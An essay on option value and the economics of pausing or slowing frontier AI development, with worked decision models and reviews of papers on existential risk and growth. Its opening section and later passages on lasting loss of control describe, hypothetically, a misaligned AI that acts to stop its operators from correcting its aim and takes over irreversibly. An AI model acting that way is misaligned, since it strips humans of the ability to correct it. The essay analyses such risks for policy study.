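# Option value and the pace of frontier AI development

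## The choice between building now and waiting

Option value is the extra value of being able to decide later, with more information, instead of committing now. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s for decisions about wild land and later applied it to investment in factories and equipment. Since 2023, some have applied it to artificial intelligence, particularly to whether the firms and governments that build the most capable systems should press ahead, proceed in stages, or stop for a time.

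*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, do most of that work. They build a system mainly by training it, which means adjusting billions of numerical settings in a neural network until its output scores well on huge quantities of text and on practice tasks. Engineers don't specify the resulting behaviour in advance. Developers can test what a system does, but they cannot yet predict with confidence from its settings what it will do in untested situations. *Alignment* research works on this problem, aiming to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them, even once the systems are more capable than the people checking them.

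A *pause* is a temporary halt to a specified part of AI development, most often the training of models more capable than today's. Safety research, existing products and work on narrower systems can continue during a pause.

The case for a pause depends heavily on the claim that one kind of failure would be irreversible, meaning impossible or far too difficult to undo. People can fix most technical failures. For example, a manufacturer can recall a car, and a regulator can ground an aircraft. Proponents of a pause argue that loss of control over AI would be different because people could no longer correct the system. An AI system that pursues the wrong aim, and is capable enough to foresee that its operators would change that aim, has a reason to stop them. If it succeeds, no later human decision can restore control. Mathematicians call an outcome with no way out an absorbing state. Extinction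 is the clearest example, and permanent loss of control would be another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration, which *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) retells, is a superintelligence told to make as many paper clips as possible. It starts by earning money on the stock market and building factories. Humanity, many times less intelligent, fails to stop it, and everything is turned into paper clips. The conclusion of this thought experiment depends mostly on the assumption that the gap in ability is so wide that resistance is hopeless. If the gap were narrower, people might shut the system down, clean up at great expense or partly recover. So people who expect AI to improve slowly enough for its operators to notice and correct mistakes can accept the rest of the argument and still doubt that the damage would be irreversible.

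### Land, factories and the price of committing

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that someone can develop now or leave wild, when nobody yet knows how much the wild land will turn out to be worth. They showed that if people will learn more about its worth, developing now must pass a stricter test than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, describe the effect as a rational person taking a less irreversible position today when they expect more information before making future choices. They found strong support for it in the choices of experimental subjects.

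The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the reasoning with a forest. Suppose a government knows what the land would yield as farmland but not what the forest is worth, since its plants may hold valuable genetic information. If the government clears the forest today, it gets the farmland whatever scientists later find. If it waits, it loses one period's crops but can keep the forest if the forest proves valuable and clear it otherwise.

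How much higher is the bar? Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, worked it out for a two-period version of the land model in which development looks better on average. Without learning, development should go ahead if it beats preservation in the first period by any amount at all. With learning, it has to beat preservation by at least

α × q × (P − D)

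where q is the chance that the land proves worth preserving, P is what it would then be worth, D is what development would yield in the second period, and α is the discount for a benefit that comes one period later. The product is the expected loss from having developed land that one would now like to have back. It shrinks to nothing if the information never comes, or if no possible finding would make anyone regret the development.

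Firms face the same kind of choice. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that most investment spending is largely irreversible and can be delayed, so a firm that invests now gives up the chance to wait for news about prices and costs. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, developed this into a general theory of when to invest. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $200 now and, from next year, will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, building today has an expected profit of $600, but waiting a year and building only if the price has risen has an expected profit of $773. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found in simulations that under quite ordinary assumptions it may be best to wait until a project's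 benefits are twice its cost.

The decision-makers in these models wait even though they are neutral about risk and maximise expected value, because waiting lets them avoid some mistakes.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry, however, proved the result only for choices that are all-or-nothing, or whose benefits rise in a straight line with the amount developed. The pace of AI development fits neither case. Later economists constructed cases involving choices of degree in which the prospect of learning leads to more commitment now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the genuine exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. Measurements of the effect's size are scarce. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, uncertainty justified more conservation, but properly valuing the forest's global benefits mattered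 considerably more.

### A two-period example

Suppose a single decision-maker can build an advanced AI system now or wait one period. A safe system is worth 100, never building is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −400. The system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and −400 is mild if catastrophe means extinction. At −900, building now would have an expected value of 0.

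Building now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

Now suppose that waiting one period reduces every value by 5 percent. If the decision-maker learns nothing in the meantime, she faces the same gamble one period later, when it is worth 0.95 × 50 = 47.5, so building now is better. In this model, a delay is a loss if nobody learns anything or makes anything safer during it.

Suppose instead that a perfect test becomes available during the wait. She builds the system if it passes and abandons it if it fails. The dangerous 10 percent of cases now contribute 0 instead of −40, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If the test catches only half of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm, a 5 percent chance of catastrophe remains. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × (90 − 20) = 66.5, still well above the 50 from building now.

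If a test catches a share *d* of dangerous systems, the value of waiting is 0.95 × (50 + 40*d*). That equals 50 when *d* is about 0.066, so waiting is worthwhile if the test catches at least one dangerous system in fifteen.

| Share of dangerous systems caught | Value of waiting | Difference from building now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 percent | 49.4 | −0.6 |
| 6.6 percent | 50.0 | 0 |
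| 50 percent | 66.5 | +16.5 |
| All | 85.5 | +35.5 |

The threshold is so low because delay lowers the expected payoff by 2.5, while a perfect test raises it by 38. That 38 is the *value of information*, or how much the test is expected to improve the later decision. Subtracting the 2.5 leaves 35.5, which is the *option value*, the advantage of waiting over building now. Economists have often conflated the two quantities, and Graham-Tomasi proposed separate names for them. A test that catches 5 percent of dangerous systems produces information worth 1.9, which is less than the 2.5 lost to delay, so building now is still better. An advocate of waiting therefore has to show that the information is worth more than the loss from delay.

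The chance of catastrophe matters even more than the quality of the test. If it is 1 percent instead of 10, building now is worth 95, while waiting for a perfect test is worth only 94.05. Below roughly 1.2 percent, even a perfect test doesn't justify a 5 percent loss from delay. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is probably between people who reason correctly from different estimates of this chance.

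The result also assumes that nothing goes wrong during the wait. A 3.5 percent chance of catastrophe during that period would eliminate the advantage of the half-reliable test. The OECD notes the same difficulty in climate policy, where waiting for better science also means more warming. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argued similarly that superintelligent AI could reduce most other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it prolongs exposure to them. On his account, delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks combined. The 5 percent figure is also open to dispute, and Bostrom has since counted the deaths of people now alive who would not live to see the benefits among the harms of delay.

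The example also assumes that the test works and that waiting will produce it. With the half-reliable test, waiting remains the better choice even if the test wrongly rejects up to about 19 percent of safe systems. A test that fails unnoticed is worse, because the decision-maker would be reassured by a meaningless pass. And if the only way to find out whether a system is dangerous is to build it, waiting does not help.

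The decision also has to follow the test. If she would build whatever the result, waiting is worth 47.5 again. Heeding the half-reliable test only 13 percent of the time would be enough if she ignored warnings at random. But a company that has spent billions on a system is more likely to find reasons to discount a warning when the system is especially valuable.

Last, the calculation assumes that nobody else builds in the meantime, which is usually true for the owner of a forest but may not be for an AI developer. Suppose a less careful rival has a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe. By the same scoring, that system is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0. A one-in-four chance that the rival finishes first is then enough to cancel the whole gain from waiting for the half-reliable test.

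### From an open letter to economic models

The idea that we should stop while we still can is much older than AI. In 1872 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that the rapid advance of machines should be "checked while we can still check it". *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) quotes this passage as a forerunner of its own argument.

Waiting became a public demand in March 2023, when *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside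 experts, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not want AI research in general to stop. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and the letter replied, "That point is now." The letter also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

When Fortune (2023) reported the letter on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune noted that the letter contained no explanation of how anyone would verify a pause. More than 31,000 people have signed since.

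Koh and Sanguanmoo read the letter as an argument for waiting in order to learn. Part of the letter fits that reading, since the signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident of the effects. But most of the work the signatories planned for the six months was meant to make systems safer, which would change the chance of catastrophe rather than just reveal it, as a test does. In the two-period example, waiting is worthwhile even if all it does is lower that chance from 10 percent to just under 9.5 percent. The case for a pause can therefore rest on better information or on safer systems, and each needs different evidence.

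Koh and Sanguanmoo call the letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal about benefits and dangers. The second reason is stronger, since three years would usually pass without a catastrophe even if the danger had been 10 percent. They were also writing in June 2026, two months before OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in parts of their training work.

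Campaigners have moved from seeking a halt for a fixed period to seeking one that lasts until certain conditions are met. A 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

Economists began modeling the problem in 2023. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman found that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. Joshua Gans studied how learning about harms affects the best rate of adoption. Charles Jones, and separately Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, asked how far to go with a dangerous technology when the risk is already known. Koh and Sanguanmoo model learning both from the passage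 of time and from scaling up the technology. They argue for a cap on how fast it may grow, adjusted as evidence comes in, because restraint now preserves the option of halting later.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the newest of these models, focuses on when to pause. Pausing early to learn is not always best in this model, because stronger AI systems may make safety research more productive and later findings have less time to go out of date. But delaying the pause to get those gains leaves earlier development unprotected. Risk in this model builds up throughout development, whereas in the two-period example it all occurs at the moment of building.

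## Modelling catastrophe as a single leap or as a risk that accrues over time

A company that loses money on one factory can make it back on the next. Most planning relies on this kind of recovery. Over many gambles with good odds, a decision-maker comes out ahead on average, and one bad result has a limited effect on the total. An absorbing state is different because no further gambles follow it.

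Suppose a technology yields benefits worth 100 a year for 50 years but carries a 10 percent chance of an accident at the outset. If the accident does damage worth 400 and the benefits then continue, the expected total drops from 5,000 to 4,960. If the accident ends everything, the expected total is 4,500. Over 500 years, the repairable accident still lowers the expected total by 40, while the terminal one lowers it by 5,000. The expected loss from an absorbing state, such as the terminal accident, is a share of everything that would have followed, so it grows with the length and quality of the future cut off.

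The chance of surviving early risks therefore multiplies the expected value of everything later. Ten launches that each carry a 1 percent chance of extinction leave a 90.4 percent chance of surviving all ten, and a successful eleventh launch cannot raise that number.

Placing a loss of control over AI in this category is an assumption. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat an AI takeover as irreversible because they expect AI capabilities to keep growing much faster than human thinking, even when people have technology to help them.

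### Hazard rates

Economists describe danger that is spread over time by its hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe within the period is

1 − e^(−H)

At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard H after a year is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. The probability is less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if catastrophe has not already happened.

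The gap between the cumulative hazard H and the probability of catastrophe is small when H is low and large when H is high. Halving an H of 0.12 roughly halves the chance of catastrophe, from 11.3 to 5.8 percent, but halving an H of 1.386 lowers it only from 75 to 50 percent. So a pessimist and an optimist who agree that a safety measure halves the hazard can still disagree about how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe.

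A constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe eventually certain. At 0.1 percent a year, the probability is about 10 percent after a century and 63 percent after a thousand years. Civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for the cumulative hazard H to stay finite. If the hazard started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every fifty years, the total risk over all future time would be about 7 percent.

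### Danger per month and danger per step

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates two sources of danger. State hazard accrues with time spent at a given level of technology. A world with nuclear arsenals runs some risk of nuclear war every year, and a widely used AI system has more chances to do harm the longer people use it. Step hazard comes with each advance to a new level, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

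Let F be the level of AI capability, running from 0 (today) to 1 (some later milestone). Let h(F) be the state hazard per month at that level, and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The hazard at any moment is h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt, where dF/dt is the pace of progress. Adding this up over the whole journey, and counting by capability instead of by months, gives

H = ∫ h(F) × (dt/dF) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

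The term dt/dF, the number of months spent per unit of capability, multiplies only the state hazard. Slowing down increases dt/dF, so more state hazard accumulates, while the step hazard is the same at any speed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the journey takes 18 months, state hazard is 0.5 percent a month, and the step hazards add up to 0.2. Then H is 0.29 and the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent. Taking 36 months over the same journey raises H to 0.38 and the chance to 32 percent. Slowing down would lower the chance of catastrophe only if researchers used the extra 18 months to cut the step hazard by more than 45 percent. Li Gan proves a general version of this result in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If safety research achieves nothing, moving computing power away from capability research always raises the chance of catastrophe, provided there is any state hazard.

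The same formula applies to a pause. During a pause, step hazard is zero but state hazard continues. The same steps remain when work resumes, so only a permanent stop removes them.

The formula treats state hazard as constant for as long as a system is in use, which may overstate the risk of a long pause. Suppose a trained model has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw, and that a flawed model causes a catastrophe after two years on average. The risk in the first year is about 2 percent. At a constant rate, that would add up to an 18 percent chance over ten years. The true figure is just under 5 percent, and it barely rises after that, because a model that has behaved well for ten years is very probably sound. Most of what looks like state hazard here is step hazard that takes time to show. This no longer holds if people keep giving the old model new powers, since a flaw that was harmless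 last year may not be harmless once the model has access to a company's bank accounts.

### The best date for a single leap

Suppose people will at some date switch on a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person. The attempt either fails permanently or succeeds and ends the other threats to civilisation, for instance by helping to contain pandemics and prevent nuclear war. Waiting gives researchers time to find and fix faults, but it leaves everyone exposed to those threats for longer. Gan credits the rule for making this trade-off to Binder (2021) and later work by Bostrom.

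Let S(t) be the chance that civilisation survives to date t without making the attempt, and p(t) the chance that an attempt at date t succeeds. The chance that things turn out well is S(t) × p(t). Waiting a little longer shrinks S in proportion to the background hazard, which we can call δ. It also raises p, in proportion to p′/p, the rate of improvement divided by the current chance of success. So waiting helps as long as

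p′/p > δ

and the best date is the one at which the two are equal.

Suppose the attempt would carry a 20 percent risk of failure today, and safety work lowers that risk at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, to 0.2 × e^(−0.3t) after t years. Under the rule, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to δ/(0.3 + δ).

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Risk accepted at launch | Chance things turn out well |
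|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 13.7 years | 0.33 percent | 98.3 percent |
| 1 percent | 6.1 years | 3.2 percent | 91.1 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.1 years | 14.3 percent | 81.0 percent |
| 7.5 percent or more | none | 20 percent | 80 percent |

Estimates of the background hazard mostly favour the top row. For natural disasters there is evidence from past catastrophes and from how long other mammal species last, which one study used to put the yearly chance of natural extinction below one in 870,000. McAleese used a similar figure to estimate that a year's delay would add 0.0001 percent of natural risk while cutting the risk from AI by about 1 percent. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that nuclear war has about a one in a thousand chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. If that were the only other danger, the best wait in this example would be 29 years.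 Ord's estimates for all dangers other than AI, including engineered pandemics, add up to somewhat under 0.1 percent a year. His estimates are careful personal judgements that nobody has a way to check.

No evidence supports the 30 percent figure. If safety work lowered the risk by only 3 percent a year, the best wait would lengthen to 61 years at a background hazard of 0.1 percent, but at 1 percent there would be no reason to wait. Slow safety progress can therefore justify a long wait or none, depending on the background hazard. The rule also compares only one moment with the next. If safety research is stalled this year but a breakthrough is likely in five years, a planner who applied the rule year by year would launch too soon.

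Different decision-makers should use different values of δ. By this rule, a government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of its own destruction would accept a 3.2 percent risk at launch, roughly ten times what humanity as a whole should accept at a background hazard of 0.1 percent. A published safety technique that cut the risk from 5 percent to 2 would therefore lead the government to go ahead with a launch it would otherwise have postponed, even though humanity would do better to keep waiting.

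This calculation has no option value as it stands, because a planner who knew both curves could choose the date today and never revisit it. In practice, nobody knows the curves.

### Why standing still is not safe

Binder's rule takes the background hazard as given, whereas *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes it depend on technology. The paper's variable A stands for the overall state of technology, including both dangerous abilities, such as engineering a virus, and protective ones, such as detecting a virus and vaccinating against it. Each level of A has its own hazard, which is always above zero.

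If technology stops for good at any level where the hazard is above zero, the hazard continues forever and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might then be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again, and repeating the century enough times would end in catastrophe.

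If technology keeps advancing, cumulative hazard can be calculated over levels of technology instead of over time, and faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. A general speed-up therefore lowers cumulative hazard if it is finite, while if it is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain and a temporary speed-up makes no difference. So if all the danger is state hazard, faster progress can raise the risk for a while but can't raise the total.

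Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why the hazard might eventually fall by treating safety as a luxury. Let x be the share of possible consumption that society keeps instead of giving up for safety, and let the hazard be proportional to A^α × x^β, with β larger than α. Better technology then raises the hazard if x stays the same, but a richer society can hold its consumption steady, spend all its new wealth on safety, and become safer. Whether it does this quickly enough depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, a planner weighing consumption against survival eventually cuts the hazard at an exponential rate, and civilisation has a chance of lasting. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly and catastrophe is certain. They cite macroeconomic estimates of γ above 1. The resulting path, on which the hazard rises and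 then falls, is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the inverted U that economists have drawn for pollution.

In their simulation, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and civilisation's chance of lasting is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain that would be lost if the leap itself carried more than about a 1.1 percent chance of catastrophe. They chose several of the inputs for clarity, so the rough size of the effect matters more than the exact figures.

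A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on this line of work, objected that the argument probably fails if today's hazard is low and the coming peak from advanced AI is high. If the hazard now is 0.01 percent a year and getting over the peak would add 0.3 to H, humanity could stay where it is for 3,000 years before running as much risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can correctly reply that, over an unlimited future, staying put also ends in catastrophe. But someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries should prefer to stay, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that concern for the short term can justify slowing. This reverses the usual case for slowing AI, which appeals to the long-term future.

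A pause is also much shorter than stagnation. Five years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year lowers the chance of survival by about half a percentage point. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, another forum post, accepts that a halt is not safe and treats the choice as a trade-off between two risks that reasonable people can weigh differently. That reading seems right. The theorem rules out stopping forever as a way to be safe, but it implies much less about a temporary stop.

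### When speed itself is the danger

The discussion so far concerns state hazard. For step hazard, the danger that comes from the advances themselves, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to the pace of technological change raised to the power ζ (zeta). Doubling the pace multiplies the hazard at each moment by 2^ζ but halves the time the advances take, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, as in the economist Charles Jones's models, the pace doesn't affect the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the total. When ζ is above 1, step hazard is convex, meaning that making two advances at once is more dangerous than making them one after the other.

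Real technology probably carries both kinds of danger, so there is a safest speed. Take a stretch of development that would last one year at the current pace, with a state hazard of s over that year and a step hazard of c, and let ζ be 2. At g times the current pace the cumulative hazard is

s/g + c × g

which is lowest when g is the square root of s/c. That is above zero whenever there is any state hazard. If s is 4 percent and c is 1 percent, the safest speed is twice the current one. If the figures are the other way round, it is half. With a state hazard of 0.1 percent and a step hazard of 10 percent, it is a tenth of the current pace, and going that slowly cuts the cumulative hazard from about 0.10 to 0.02.

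The working paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) stated that acceleration typically decreases the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. By December 2025, a new version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) instead described the growth rate that minimises risk as "typically positive" and possibly high. Below that rate, according to this version, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk. The later claim is more careful because it allows that progress can be too fast.

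Some readers have kept only the older message. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, takes the new version to mean that slowing down makes sense only under "extremely narrow conditions", even though it quotes the passage in which convex step hazard makes faster growth more dangerous. The safest speed can be above zero and still be far below today's.

### Does the result carry over to AI?

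In conference slides titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) list three beliefs someone would need to hold before using their result to argue for faster AI development: that AI will soon carry out or speed up technological development across the board, that the hazard depends mainly on the state of technology or does not rise much faster than the pace of development, and that policymakers will balance consumption against safety optimally.

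The belief that AI speeds up everything matters because the theorem covers only balanced acceleration, in which every influence on the hazard moves forward together. In the paper's own counterexample of unbalanced acceleration, the hazard is A × x, where x shrinks with calendar time as (1 + t)^(−2), however fast technology moves. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of lasting survival is zero.

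AI may well look like this. Courts, legislatures and international agreements work at roughly the speed they always have, and some safety research needs time to watch how systems behave. If stronger AI did most of the safety research, x would speed up too and the balanced case would come closer. So people who want to speed up and people who want to slow down disagree partly about which protections depend on calendar time and which depend on capability. The slides also state that the result has no bearing on whether to slow particular sectors of AI development, and a pause in training stronger models would be one such slowdown.

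How the hazard varies with pace is just as unsettled. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of danger from development itself. There are good reasons to expect this hazard to be convex in pace, since a developer that trains the next model before anyone has understood the last one loses the chance to learn from its faults. But one safety method can sometimes protect against many dangers at once, as monitoring wastewater can give early warning of many pathogens, and fast progress then spreads spending on protection over more advances. Because of this effect, and assuming optimal policy, they find that a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 at the values in their simulation. That limit applies only once society has begun to give up consumption for safety. Before then the limit is 1, and their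 simulation places today's society at that earlier stage. They find this feature of the simple model unappealing, and it disappears if the first small sacrifices for safety are very effective. They also grant that many safety measures, such as protective equipment that every laboratory needs, cannot cover several dangers at once.

I find the belief about policymakers the hardest of the three to accept.

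Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments spend far less on preventing existential catastrophe than even an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion about AI, finding that a planner acting for humankind would spend far more than is spent now to lower the risk of extinction. When policy lags this badly, governments won't necessarily respond faster if dangerous technology arrives faster.

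In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, progress makes the world safer largely because society becomes rich sooner and so imposes severe rules on dangerous technology sooner. The result therefore does not support lighter regulation either, and they state that they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different problem early on. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Aschenbrenner's 2020 version tied the danger to consumption, but technology plausibly drives the worst risks. A richer society's willingness to consume less would therefore not necessarily protect it. The 2024 model lets technology raise the hazard directly, which answers much of this objection. It still assumes that giving up consumption improves safety at a good rate, and nobody has measured that rate for AI.

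### Catastrophes that leave something behind

Many AI disasters would not be absorbing, because people could recover from them. An AI-assisted attack could shut down a country's power grid for weeks and kill thousands of people, yet leave everyone else able to rebuild and regulate. The survival formula should include only the share of disasters that leads to a terminal outcome. The rest should be counted as ordinary losses, however terrible, and they may prompt precautions that prevent something worse.

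Recovery adds risk, though, as the 1924 example shows. If a disaster sets civilisation back a century, it has to pass through the same dangerous levels again, and a hundred extra years at 0.1 percent a year would carry a nearly 10 percent risk of a final catastrophe. The argument from wealth also weakens. If a disaster would cut everyone's consumption by a fixed proportion, the share of income that people will give up to avoid it doesn't rise as they get richer, so growth alone gives them no reason to spend a larger share on safety.

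Lasting loss of control is a harder case because people could survive it. Growiec and Prettner count as existential any outcome in which humans live on but remain locked in a drastically worse condition. Such a state is still absorbing, but its value need not be zero. If a failed launch leaves half the value of a good future instead of none, the best wait under Binder's rule becomes 2.3 years shorter in the example with safety improving by 30 percent a year. It falls from 13.7 to 11.4 years at the lower background hazard and from 6.1 to 3.8 at the higher. If a failed launch is as bad as a good future is good, and so worse than extinction, the best wait is 2.3 years longer than when a failed launch leaves no value. These shifts are modest compared with the effect of the background hazard or the speed of safety progress.

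Survival after a takeover might also be temporary. Growiec and Prettner consider cases in which extinction comes later, through a random event or because the AI gains a new ability. In these cases the risk of extinction continues after the takeover, and people can no longer lower it.

Humans might also lose control gradually, without any single event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that smaller harms accumulate, weakening economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. A hazard that depends only on the current level of technology cannot represent this, because the danger grows over time even if the technology doesn't change. Suppose the yearly hazard starts at zero and rises steadily by 0.1 percentage points a year as societies hand over more decisions. The total risk is then 1.2 percent over five years and 4.9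 percent over ten, about four times as much. Pausing the training of stronger models wouldn't stop this build-up if businesses and governments kept handing over decisions to existing systems. Bostrom made a related point about slow declines in 2002, that early choices may settle the outcome long before it arrives. Society could then lose the option to turn back without noticing.

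## Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists who apply option value to AI disagree about how people would learn of a danger in time to turn back from it. In *learning by waiting*, people gain information over time while holding the technology where it is. In *learning by doing*, they gain it only by developing the technology further or using it more widely.

The decision-maker in the two-period example learned by waiting, but someone who could learn only by building would gain nothing from a delay. Wanting to decide with more information can therefore be a reason to slow down or to speed up, depending on where the information comes from.

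### A disaster that may never come

Acemoglu and Lensman describe an economy with many sectors, such as banking, health care and schools, that all start with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The harms they have in mind include mass unemployment, AI-aided cyberattacks and disinformation that damages democracy. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but if one is, it has the same chance of arriving each year. Once it arrives, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to remove language models even after everyone could see that the models harmed learning.

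A planner who runs this economy for everyone's benefit changes her mind as time passes. Let μ be her belief that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming. For each year without a disaster, μ falls by about

λ × μ × (1 − μ)

She then compares, sector by sector, what switching gains now with what it might cost later. Switching is worthwhile when

α × Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck)

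The left side is the extra output from switching. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ × λ is the hazard rate, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. A stuck sector loses the output it would have had from the old technology and keeps suffering damage from the new one.

Sectors differ in δ, the yearly damage a disaster would do there, expressed as a multiple of the new technology's quality. Solving the inequality for δ gives a threshold, L. A sector should switch once its δ is below

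L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − r) / (μ × λ × η) − r / (ρ − g_O)]

Here r is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's, g_O and g_N are the two technologies' growth rates, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. L rises as disaster comes to seem less likely and as the new technology improves relative to the old one, so the sectors with the least to lose switch first and the most dangerous ones switch last.

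### Why adoption starts slowly

To illustrate the size of the effect, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old and new technologies start at equal quality, with the old one growing by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The discount rate is 4 percent. A disaster would do damage worth between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. They set the initial probability of disaster at 20 percent, double the median of about 10 percent that AI experts gave in a survey on existential risk, because they also wanted to count lesser harms.

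On these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher. Their formula gives this path:

| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors switched, 2.6 percent growth | Sectors switched, 3.8 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | none | none |
| 10 | 13 percent | none | under 1 percent |
| 20 | 8 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
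| 30 | 5 percent | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 | 3 percent | 78 percent | 30 percent |
| 50 | 2 percent | all | 58 percent |
| 60 | 1 percent | all | all |

The figures depend heavily on the 20-year average, for which there is no evidence. If an impending disaster took five years on average to arrive, years without one would be much stronger evidence of safety, and full adoption at the lower growth rate would take about half as long.

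Adoption is gradual because a disaster traps only the sectors that have already switched. It is also convex, or faster over time, even though the belief in disaster falls fastest in the early years, because the planner's decision about each sector depends on the proportion by which that belief falls. When it halves from 8 to 4 percent, the expected loss from any given level of damage also halves, so the planner can accept sectors roughly twice as dangerous.

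Gradual adoption is optimal in all the variations that Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) examine, but the optimal pace does not always accelerate. In their online appendix, they find that if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology, but not in how much damage it could do, learning favours adoption that slows over time.

### When faster progress is a reason to wait

In the table, the technology that improves faster enters use sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it quickly becomes much better than the old one. It then spreads more slowly, and by year 30 only half as many sectors use it as use the slower-improving technology.

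In this model, faster growth lowers the best level of adoption for two reasons. First, damage grows with the technology's quality, so a sector stuck with a faster-improving technology faces faster-growing damage. Second, delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit. When benefits grow at g_N and the planner discounts them at ρ, one year's benefit is about ρ − g_N of the total, or 1.4 percent at the lower growth rate and 0.2 percent at the higher. As growth approaches the discount rate, the total grows without limit, the share lost to a year's delay shrinks toward zero, and the best level of adoption falls to zero.

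This result depends on narrow assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman have to assume that growth stays below the discount rate, because otherwise the total the planner maximizes is infinite. Their example therefore doesn't cover AI that raises growth well above 4 percent a year. The result also reverses when they fix the damage at a constant amount instead of letting it scale, so that faster growth calls for faster adoption. Adoption is also much quicker overall in that case, because the technology eventually becomes productive enough to be worth using even after a disaster.

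They think most of the feared harms from AI grow as models improve, since better language makes for better disinformation. That is plausible for cyberattacks too, but less obvious for cheating in schools, where a model that writes passable essays may already have done most of the damage.

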